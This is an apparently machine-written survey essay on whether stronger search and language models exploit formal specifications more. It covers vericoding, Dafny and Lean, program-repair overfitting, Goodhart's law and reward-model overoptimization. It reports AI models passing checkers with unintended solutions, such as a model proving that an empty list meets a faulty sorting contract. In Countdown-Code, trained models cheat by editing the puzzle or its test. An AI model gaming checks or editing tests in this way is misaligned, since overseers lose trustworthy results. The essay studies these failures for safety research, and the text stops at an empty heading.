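# Whether stronger optimizers exploit formal specifications more

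## What does it mean to exploit a formal specification?

A formal specification is a condition that a computer can check, such as a set of tests a program must pass, a logical statement about what a program returns, or a theorem that needs a proof. For most of the history of computing, people wrote both the specification and the work that had to meet it. Automated search now produces much of that work. Repair tools edit a faulty program repeatedly until its tests pass, compilers look for faster equivalents of the code they receive, and language models write programs and proofs until a verifier accepts one.

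A search of this kind returns any result that passes the specification. Often that result is what the specification's writer wanted, but sometimes it meets the written condition without doing what the writer intended. Whether this happens more often as the search gets stronger is an open question, and the evidence is scattered across work on program repair, compilers, verified programming and theorem proving.

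### A contract that the empty list satisfies

One very small case contains most of what matters. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them, a task they call vericoding. One item, which they took from an older benchmark named CLEVER, is meant to describe a function that sorts a list of integers and removes the duplicates. Its contract has two conditions. The result must be in ascending order, and for every integer x:

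x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

This contract looks right on a first reading. A language model answered with a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list, along with a short proof that the function meets the contract. The proof checker accepted the proof, and the proof is correct. No integer x is in the empty list, so the left side of the condition is always false. The right side is also always false, because x occurs zero times in the empty list, not once. The two sides are therefore equivalent for every x, and an empty list is trivially in order.

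The empty list is the most extreme case. Whenever x is missing from the result, both sides are false, so the contract never requires any number to appear. The function may return any selection from the input, as long as it is in order and has no repeats. A comment in the file gives one expected answer, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. Because each of these six values can be included or left out, the contract permits 2⁶ = 64 outputs for that input, only one of which the author wanted. A small fix would be to require that every number in the input occur exactly once in the result, and that every number in the result come from the input.

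In this example, the *specification* is the two conditions, and the *checker* is the program that decides whether they hold, here Lean. A *candidate* is anything the search submits to the checker. A candidate that passes the checker is an *intended solution* if it does what the specification's author wanted, like a function that sorts and deduplicates, and an *unintended solution* if it does not, like the function that returns the empty list. A function that returned its input unchanged would be neither, since no proof could get it past the checker.

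*Specification exploitation* means returning an unintended solution, which a model can do without cunning. In vericoding the model receives no prose description of the task, so it may have had little besides the contract to go on, and a blind enumeration of short programs would have reached the empty list even sooner. Bursuc and colleagues present the empty list as a model exploiting an incomplete specification, but elsewhere they write of models "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak". Both descriptions are fair. What the model "knew" can stay an open question, because it does not affect whether the specification's author got the wrong program.

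### Test suites, Dafny and Lean

The most familiar kind of specification is a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should give. The checker runs the candidate program on each input and compares its output with the expected one. A sorting routine has endlessly many possible inputs and a suite tries only a handful, so testing can reveal bugs but can seldom show that none remain. Shellshock, a security flaw, remained in the Bash shell for 25 years. A program can even pass by containing little more than a table of the expected answers. For this reason, Bursuc and colleagues kept the unit tests away from their models and ran them only afterwards, as an extra check.

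A verification language lets the programmer state conditions for all inputs at once. Of these languages, Dafny appears most often in recent research on AI-written code. The author of a Dafny method writes a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet; together they form the method's contract. Dafny turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, without running the program. For a loop, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, the programmer also supplies an invariant, and Dafny has to prove that it holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop ends. The Dafny website promises "provably correct code (w.r.t. specifications)", which means the proof covers only what the specification states.

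*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that meets its formal specification without doing the intended task. One method in the paper's data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. The paper's tool replaced the body of the method with a single line that returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The benchmark that supplied the example had labelled the method's contract as strong.

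Silva and colleagues define these labels using A(x), the set of outputs that the postcondition permits on input x. A specification is strong if at least one input meets the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. It is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some input, infeasible if A(x) is empty for some input, and vacuous if no input meets the precondition. By this standard, 3,323 of the 3,910 verified methods they examined, about 85%, have weak specifications. Strength measures how much freedom a specification leaves, which is related to whether it captures the author's intent but is not the same thing. A weak specification may be deliberate. For example, a method that finds the position of the largest number in a list can reasonably return either position when two numbers tie. A strong specification can also miss the author's intent, because the single output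 it permits may be one that nobody wanted.

Lean belongs to another family of tools, proof assistants. A user states a theorem and builds a proof with whatever automation is available, and the machine checks every step. The theorem statement is the specification, whether the theorem is pure mathematics or a claim about a program, as in the sorting example.

Lean relies on its kernel, a comparatively small program that only checks finished proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains why a small kernel is enough. The software that finds a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, and nobody has to trust it, because it must express its result in the kernel's own language, and the kernel then checks that result from scratch. The check is the same whether a neural network or a student found the proof. If the kernel is sound, no amount of search will produce an accepted proof of a false statement.

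### Three failures that are easy to confuse

When a checker accepts something the specification's author wanted it to reject, the specification may have left something out or stated something wrongly, or the checker may have a bug.

A specification has an omission when everything it states is correct but it leaves out something its author needed. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found an omission in IronFleet, a verified library that keeps several copies of a server in sync. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so the server has to recognise duplicates and execute each request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still verified. The developers replied that they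 had known about the gap and that their intended guarantee did not include executing each request exactly once. Whether the altered server is an unintended solution therefore depends partly on whom one asks, but an application that relied on the missing property would get wrong results from it.

A misstatement is a condition that differs from the one the author meant. Chapar, another system in the same study, came with an example program meant to check that a photo is present whenever the post announcing it is. The assertion checked for the post again instead of the photo, inside a branch that runs only when the post is present, so it could never fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean theorems and found similar errors in mathematical statements. Some formulas change meaning because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers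 stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The paper also describes a combinatorics problem whose hypotheses required that no number below N be a period of a certain sequence. Zero is a period of any sequence, so the hypotheses contradicted one another, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A statement that is true only because its conditions can never all hold together is vacuous, and a prover can prove it in a line or two.

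In theorem proving, a misformalization is a formal statement that does not match the informal problem because it omits or misstates something. Ammanamanchi and colleagues separate the two causes because fixing an omission means adding missing content, while fixing a misstatement means correcting existing content. An omission makes the problem easier, while a misstatement may make it easier, impossible or merely different. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment for testing how well models translate prose into formal specifications, calls a specification sound if it accepts only input-output pairs that the author would accept, and complete if it accepts all of them. People often call a contract with a missing requirement "incomplete", but in these terms it is unsound. Only a failure of soundness lets unintended solutions through. A failure of completeness makes the checker reject good work,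 which is inconvenient but visible.

A defective checker passes candidates that do not meet the specification, however good the specification is. IronFleet's build tool, for example, could report any program as verified after the underlying prover had crashed. Engineers can fix such a defect once for every specification that depends on the checker, but they have to find omissions and misstatements in the specifications contract by contract. These omissions and misstatements are the main concern when asking how stronger search affects specifications.

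### What a formal check removes

Formal checking is still valuable despite these problems. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems and found 16. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, three were in verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although distributed protocols are notoriously hard to implement. By comparison, the bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs from a single year. Those systems are larger and far more heavily used, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but it is impressive that more than eight months of deliberate searching turned up no protocol bugs in the verified systems.

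Their explanation is redundancy. A verified component can misbehave only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. For human programmers this is a strong protection, because their coding mistakes are more or less random and unlikely to coincide with a gap in the specification.

That reasoning is weaker when a search writes the code. A search keeps a candidate because the checker accepts it, so if the checker is sound, every wrong program that survives has an error the specification doesn't rule out. How often this happens depends on what the search proposes, and a language model trained on human code will mostly propose code like people's. But the argument from redundancy relied heavily on coding errors being independent of specification errors, and that independence can no longer be assumed.

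Stricter proof checking does not ensure that a specification captures what was intended, either. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists four levels of assurance, from the tick marks in an ordinary editor to a tool that rebuilds a suspect proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted copy. Each level rules out more kinds of error and trickery, but the user still has to trust that the formal statement means what it was supposed to mean. The manual separates the validity of a proof from the meaning of the theorem's statement, and the kernel checks only the proof. *AxDafny* (2026), a study of AI-written Dafny code, likewise treats the specification as trusted in its evaluation. It checks that the model has not altered the specification or taken a vacuous shortcut, and warns of "misplaced confidence" where the specification itself is at fault.

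### Guaranteed-safe AI and two views of the problem

The stakes are highest when the safety of AI systems depends on this kind of checking, as it would under the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines guaranteed-safe AI by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not. In one of the paper's examples, AI-driven medical research, the specification might limit how harmful the molecules that the system identifies can be.

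This approach is attractive for the same reason as Lean's kernel. Finding a safe design may take an immense and opaque search, but checking the accompanying proof is comparatively easy, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. Humans would need to understand only the checker, not the AI system, but they would also need the right specification. The guarantee does not cover anything the safety specification or the world model leaves out, and an AI system that proposes designs until the verifier accepts one is in the same position as the model that returned the empty list.

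One view is that stronger search will find more unintended solutions. Every ambitious specification has loopholes, and a strong search will find many that a weak one would miss if exploiting them improves its score. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They say a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimizes against it, so a safety specification may have to be highly accurate when the system is a strong optimizer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, judging that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole in verification that raises their reward.

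The other view is that people and quick automated checks catch most such cases. A specification is usually much shorter than the program that meets it, so a reviewer can read it, and many unintended solutions are obviously wrong. Anyone who ran the sorting function once would have rejected it. Silva and colleagues automatically determined whether a contract was weak or strong for 91.3% of their methods. On this view, stronger AI also helps, since it can criticise a draft specification or produce cases on which two drafts differ, and a suspiciously easy proof is often the first sign that a theorem statement is wrong.

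These views could both be right, since one concerns how many unintended solutions a search produces and the other concerns how many get past review. They disagree about whether more unintended solutions remain after review as the search gets stronger, and whether a reviewer who easily rejects an empty list would also notice one missing case in ten thousand lines of verified code.

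## Why might stronger search find more unintended solutions?

A specification can often be satisfied in more wrong ways than right ones, so a search that doesn't distinguish between them will mostly find wrong ones. For its example input, the faulty sorting contract permits 63 wrong outputs and one right one. This imbalance affects weak and strong searches alike, so it doesn't explain why a stronger search would return a larger share of unintended solutions. Something else has to change with strength, and a small model makes it easier to see what.

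### A search that stops at the first success

Suppose a search draws independent candidates one at a time. Each candidate is an intended solution with probability c and an unintended one with probability u, and the checker rejects everything else. The search returns the first candidate that passes, or nothing if none passes within N draws.

The chance that it returns anything is 1 − (1 − c − u)ᴺ, which grows with N. But once a candidate has passed, the chance that it is unintended is

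u / (u + c)

and this is the same at the third draw as at the three-thousandth. So the unintended share, meaning the fraction of accepted solutions that are unintended, does not depend on the budget at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an equivalent formula for a system that picks at random among all the candidates a verifier accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, draw the pessimistic conclusion that resampling can never lower the probability of a false positive. In this simple setting it cannot raise that probability either.

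On a fairly easy task with c = 0.1 and u = 0.01, the search succeeds about 69% of the time with ten draws and practically always with 1,000. In both cases, one in eleven of the solutions it returns is unintended. The larger search returns more unintended solutions in total because it returns more solutions overall, but any one accepted solution is no more likely to be unintended.

### Harder tasks, scores and better guesses

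Real searches cover many tasks, and c and u differ between them. Suppose half the tasks are like the easy one. The other half are much harder, with c = 0.00001 and u = 0.001, so unintended solutions to them are a hundred times as common as intended ones. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 tasks of each kind, with the number of unintended solutions in brackets.

| Search | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Unintended share overall |
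|---|---|---|---|
| 10 draws per task | 688 (63) | 10 (10) | about 10% |
| 1,000 draws per task | 1,000 (91) | 636 (630) | about 44% |
| 1,000 draws, with c on hard tasks raised to 0.001 | 1,000 (91) | 865 (432) | about 28% |

Both kinds of task are the same in the first and second rows. Only the budget is larger, which lets the search return answers to tasks where most of the available answers are bad. This effect depends on the hard tasks having a worse ratio of u to c, and it would disappear if u shrank in proportion to c. A worse ratio is plausible because a correct solution to a hard problem needs more things to go right, while returning an empty list or a zero is about equally easy for any problem.

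The model also implies that solutions found after a long search are more likely to be unintended. On the easy tasks, 99.7% of searches succeed within 50 draws, so a solution found later almost certainly belongs to a hard task. About 99% of these late solutions are unintended, compared with about 13% of those found within 50 draws.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped maths problems by how many attempts a language model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that did the same rechecking found far fewer errors (24% and 13% in the five-to-eight-attempt group) but the same upward trend. The trend is more informative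 than the percentages themselves, because the attempt budgets are tiny and a maths verifier is a looser check than a proof assistant.

Iyengar's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Anything that passes after a long search on problems like those is probably a false positive.

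Many searches collect every candidate that passes and return the best by some score, such as speed or length, instead of stopping at the first success. Suppose that on the easy task, any unintended solution outscores every intended one, as might happen if the score is speed and the unintended solutions skip some of the work. The search then returns an unintended solution whenever it has drawn at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − u)ᴺ. This probability is about 9.6% at ten draws and over 99.9% at 1,000. At 1,000 draws, the search has also found about a hundred intended solutions, but it discards them all. Unlike in the previous case, the probability rises on a single easy task where only the number of draws changes.

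A score can also make unintended solutions rarer as search gets stronger. If every intended solution outscored every unintended one, the same search would return an unintended solution in 3.7% of runs at ten draws and almost never at 1,000. Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of draws grows, the search's reliability comes to depend on how reliable the candidates at the very top of the score range are. Whether they are more or less reliable than the average accepted candidate depends on the score and has to be measured.

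The third row of the table shows a more welcome kind of strength, in which the optimizer is better at locating good solutions. Raising c on the hard tasks to 0.001 cuts the overall share from 44% to 28%, and the number of hard tasks solved as intended rises from about 6 in 1,000 to 432. The share falls because c rises while u stays the same. An optimizer that only got better at passing the checker would raise both. If both became ten times as large on the hard tasks, the share at 1,000 draws would rise to 54%. The effect of greater capability therefore depends on whether a model has become better at guessing what people want or only at passing the checker.

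### Counting the patches that pass

Researchers can observe the ratio unusually directly in program repair. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet. Both identify statements that may have caused a defect and try edits to them. A patch that passes every test is called plausible. A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch, and is the repair field's version of an unintended solution.

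The study used 69 real defects from eight open-source programs. For each defect, Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces (1,104 in total) by varying how many statements the tools could edit and how complicated the edits could be. For 45 of the defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on every space for the other 24 defects, for a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

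Correct patches were rare even there. No search space contained more than four correct patches for any defect, and for 15 of the 24 defects, none contained more than one. Plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, except for the PHP interpreter, where they were only tens of times as common. The interpreter's test suite has 8,471 tests, while no other program in the study has more than 773.

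The way these tools work helps explain the abundance. A typical edit adds a condition to an "if" statement, and the tests only check whether the program takes the right branch on the tested inputs. If some variable equals 7 whenever the bug shows up in testing, a patch that checks for 7 may pass, and so may patches with many other conditions that are coincidentally true at the right points in the tests.

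These are counts of what a space contains, but u and c also depend on where the search looks first. In its standard space, leaving php aside, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches, of which 7 were correct. Yet the first plausible patch it found was correct for five of the nine defects that had any. Prophet tries candidates in an order learned from human programmers' patches, which evidently offsets much of the imbalance. SPR searches the same space using hand-written rules of thumb. Over all 24 defects, its first plausible patch was correct for 11 and wrong for 10, compared with 15 and 7 for Prophet.

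Bigger search spaces mostly made things worse. The largest has more than twelve times as many patch templates as the standard one, and it contains correct patches for all 24 defects instead of 19. These are the combined results for the 24 defects:

| Tool and search space | First plausible patch correct | First plausible patch wrong | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard | 15 | 7 | 2 |
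| Prophet, largest | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, standard | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, largest | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Among the runs that produced a patch, the share whose patch was wrong rose from 32% to 65% for Prophet and from 48% to 56% for SPR. All of these figures understate how often the tools were wrong, because they leave out the 45 defects for which any plausible patch in the search spaces would have been wrong. Prophet's advantage over SPR also disappeared in the largest space, so its learned ordering worked less well as the number of candidate patches grew.

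Part of the decline is due to lack of time, and the php results make it possible to separate the causes. When Long and Rinard let Prophet write conditions that used "less than" and compared two variables, the number of correct first patches fell from 10 to 7 and the number of wrong ones rose from 3 to 6. No run timed out, and correct patches existed for the same 13 defects. When they let it edit 2,000 statements rather than 200, correct first patches also fell from 10 to 7, but wrong ones fell from 3 to 2, and four runs found nothing in time. Adding places to edit mainly slowed the search, while allowing richer conditions produced more wrong patches. Thirteen is a small number of defects, but this comparison separates the causes better than the overall totals do.

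### Richer languages and more false candidates

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, found a related pattern in program synthesis and proved part of it. In the synthesis they studied, the user supplies a logical specification and a grammar, which fixes the set of expressions the tool may write. The tool's learner proposes an expression that fits all the examples it has seen so far, and an oracle either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample. The learner then tries again with the counterexample added to its examples.

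Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit every example so far but violate the specification. They prove that if one grammar contains another, the larger one has at least as much potential for overfitting on the same examples. The proof is short because every such expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

They also prove, by counting, that with a rich enough grammar, no fixed number of examples is always sufficient. For example, there are 1,024 functions that return yes or no for each of ten inputs, but only 180 different sets of two examples (45 pairs of inputs, with four possible pairs of answers for each). A set of examples can single out at most one function, so any grammar that can express more than 180 of these functions includes one that no two examples single out. If the user wants that function,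 a false candidate will also fit whichever two examples the tool is given.

They tested this by running five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, ranging from simple equalities to full integer arithmetic. The problems ask for loop invariants, like those that Dafny needs. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem, and as the grammars got richer, every tool failed on more problems that it had solved with a simpler grammar. In 67% of the cases where a richer grammar slowed down one of the tools, LoopInvGen, it took the same number of rounds as before, which suggests that the larger search space caused the slowdown. In 27%, it took more rounds, which suggests overfitting. On one problem, the number of rounds rose from 19 with a simple grammar to 88 with the richest.

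The oracle checked each of those extra candidates against the full specification, so overfitting slowed the search but did not produce a wrong answer. If the tool had checked candidates only against the examples, as in ordinary testing, it would have returned the first false candidate. Padhi and colleagues do not apply their definition of overfitting to tools whose specification is only a list of examples, since any program that fits the list then counts as correct. But the proof still works if we replace "violates the specification" with "is not what the author wanted", because enlarging a search space never removes an unintended solution.

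Enlarging the grammar never removes an intended solution either, so the theorem does not settle what happens to the ratio of unintended to intended solutions. A grammar can easily be too small. LoopInvGen could not solve the 88-round problem with only equalities, and Long and Rinard's standard space had no correct patch for five of the defects. Padhi and colleagues propose keeping the rich grammar but changing the order of the search. Their modified tool interleaves several grammars and gradually tries more expressive expressions. It solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the competition's winner solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. In terms of the small model, trying simple expressions early is a better guess about where good solutions lie.

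### Goodhart's law

People who worry about very strong optimizers usually argue more generally, often starting from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, each of which needs different assumptions: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

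Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If a measure equals the true goal plus random error, the candidates with the highest measured values tend to have large errors as well as real merit. Manheim and Garrabrant represent selection as a threshold that a candidate must clear, and the problem worsens as the threshold rises. A pass/fail checker has a fixed threshold, so drawing more candidates doesn't worsen the problem. Drawing more worsens it only when the highest-scoring candidate is chosen, and even then that candidate is still the best bet, as Garrabrant points out in the earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

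That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, while errors with a heavier power-law tail than the goal can make the goal fall as the measure rises among the top scorers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), however, shows that picking the best of n samples avoids the severe form of this failure if extreme scores are rare enough. The small model assumes that every unintended solution outscores every intended one, which is close to the worst case.

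In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but diverges from it at the extremes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and quality 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Of the two common outputs, the better one scores higher. Sampling once gives an average quality of 0.74. Taking the top scorer of four samples raises this to 0.84, but with 100 samples it falls to 0.47, because the samples usually include the rare bad output. Someone who tested the system with only a few samples would conclude that more search helps.

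*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this rise and fall. An agent with limited capabilities can do well by maximizing a specified reward. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than one acting without any information about what people want, unless the reward specification contains an astronomical amount of information. The theorem concerns agents that maximize a reward, so it does not directly apply to a search that stops at the first program to pass.

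Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes how the measure relates to the goal. Choosing among finished programs is not such an intervention, because it doesn't change how they behave, but an optimizer that can edit its own tests could make one. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. If that agent wanted a particular unintended outcome and understood the checker, it could deliberately raise u, which the small model treats as fixed. The share would then grow with the agent's skill, even in a search that stops at the first success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial Goodhart because the models of the time were too weak for it, and cautioned that its measured trends might break down once models were strong enough.

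### Extreme solutions and patched specifications

In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects the highest-scoring outcome for most written goals to be a strange extreme, because maximizing one quantity tends to push everything the formula leaves out to extreme values. For example, an AI system that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make them as tiny as possible. A weaker system might never find such options and so appear to work as intended.

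This argument requires selection on a score and a search space large enough to contain the extremes. Yudkowsky observes that even with a pass/fail specification, the extremes can return if any stage of the search ranks candidates, including a stage meant only to save disk space. For instance, a tool that tries short programs first ranks them by length, which favours returning the empty list.

Yudkowsky also assumes that what people want is too complicated to write down in full. If it were simple, someone could specify it completely, and even the most extreme solution would be good. This assumption is much more plausible for human values than for many programming tasks. A couple of conditions are enough to correctly specify sorting a list and removing its duplicates, whereas "acceptable effects on the world" may never have a complete specification.

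Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, argues that when people forbid an unintended solution, a strong search will find the most similar solution that the new rule does not cover. In its main example, an AI system maximizes human happiness, and its programmers forbid it from giving people heroin. It switches to cocaine, then to drugs that are not on the programmers' list of banned drugs, then to paying humans to administer them. The argument applies only if the search can move from a blocked solution to similar ones, there are too many similar solutions for anyone to list, and nobody has given the system an exact criterion for what is wanted.

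The sorting contract meets the first precondition. If its author had only forbidden empty results, a function that returns just the smallest number would have passed, and 62 of the 63 wrong outputs for the example input would have remained. The full fix removes all 63 because sorting has an exact criterion. The synthesis loop that Padhi and colleagues studied also blocks one false candidate after another, for up to 88 rounds in their example. It can end with a correct answer because the oracle has the complete specification from the start, unlike an author who adds rules by hand each time something goes wrong.

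How much a partial fix helps depends heavily on how the search chooses a solution. Suppose a fix to the easy task rules out nine-tenths of the unintended solutions, so that u falls from 0.01 to 0.001. For a search that stops at the first success, the share of runs that return an unintended solution drops from 9% to 1%. But a search that makes 1,000 draws and scores unintended solutions highest still returns an unintended solution in 63% of runs.

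In the comments on the Arbital article, a reader named Paul accepted the argument but doubted that it would matter much, because maximizing something while ruling out a few bad cases seemed to him such a hopeless design that sensible developers would not try it. The article's author suggested that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Some ordinary software already does this, at least approximately, by searching for the fastest program that passes a given set of tests.

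## How can optimizer strength and exploitation be measured?

In the small model, the probabilities that a search draws an intended or an unintended solution are given, but in practice nobody knows them. Researchers have to pick a measurable proxy for the strength of a search, decide which fraction or count to report, and find out which accepted solutions do what the specification's author wanted. The same data can show exploitation rising or falling depending on how they count.

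### Samples, search spaces, training and capability

The simplest measure of strength is the number of candidates a search tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from language models. With a repair tool, one can just as easily vary the size of the search space, as Long and Rinard did. A language model can in principle write any program, so the size of its search space matters much less than which programs it is likely to write.

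When a model trains against a checker, researchers can measure optimizer strength by counting training steps or calls to the checker. One training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* made about 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier. Equal amounts of training can have very different effects on different models, so training steps are most informative when comparing stages of a single run. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models on an arithmetic puzzle that a model could either solve or evade by editing the puzzle or its test. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2% of which showed cheating, and repeated the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on over 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

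Comparisons between models usually use release dates or general benchmark scores to measure strength. These are the vaguest measures because they do not separate skill at working out what people want from skill at passing checks.

### How far selection moves a model

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A common way to express how hard this selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs before and after selection. It is zero if selection leaves the probabilities of the model's outputs unchanged, and it grows as they move apart. The usual formula for best-of-n is

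log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, 1,000 samples give 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In the paper's example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only 1 earns a reward. Selection can at most make the output 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

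With any pass/fail checker, as in this example, the divergence levels off once the search is practically certain to find a candidate that passes. It settles at log(1/p), where p is the chance that a single candidate passes. On the small model's easy task, p is 0.11, so the divergence settles at about 2.2. Beyond that point, more samples change neither the divergence nor the unintended share.

Divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Divergence can increase through changes that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence.

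### What happened with learned reward models

That paper, from 2022, is the best-known attempt to measure how optimization against an imperfect score goes wrong. Its scores came from reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed

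d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). The paper also compared generating models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model noticeably more.

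*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that with M preference comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only doubles the divergence worth using.

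Formal specifications differ from reward models in ways that make these curves hard to transfer. A reward model gives a score, so its user can move the threshold for acceptance, but a test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than those from a smaller one. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did. A test suite's errors are also persistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, whereas random errors tend to average out during training.

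### Shares, rates and counts

Researchers can report exploitation per accepted solution, per task tried, or as a total. These measures can move in different directions, as the invented figures below show.

| | Tasks tried | Solutions accepted | Unintended solutions | Per accepted solution | Per task tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| New tool, same tasks | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 8% |
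| Later tool, wider use | 10,000 | 9,500 | 190 | 2% | 1.9% |

The share of accepted solutions that are unintended falls at every step, while their number rises. The share matters for deciding whether to trust a single solution, but someone responsible for everything the tool produces also cares about the number. With the later tool, that person has to examine 50 accepted solutions to find each bad one, compared with five for the old tool. A paper's "cheating rate", or the "hack rate" in work on Dafny training, may use any of these denominators.

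Something similar happens in real data from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with a limited original test suite and a later, much larger one. Iyengar found that the fraction of a model's wrong programs that pass the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues, whose samples Iyengar reused, found that the fraction of passing programs that are wrong falls as models improve.

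Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, and those few are probably close to right. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90% (invented figures). Wrong programs that pass then make up 1.4% of the weak model's attempts and 3.1% of the strong model's. As a share of passing programs, however, they make up 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one.

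Counting suspicious attempts instead of accepted solutions can make exploitation look much more common. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 attempts by a coding model, 60 of which (8.6%) contained a hacking pattern, usually memorized sample answers. But 59 of those 60 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. Only one of the 566 attempts that passed (0.18%) contained a hacking pattern.

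### Deciding which solutions are unintended

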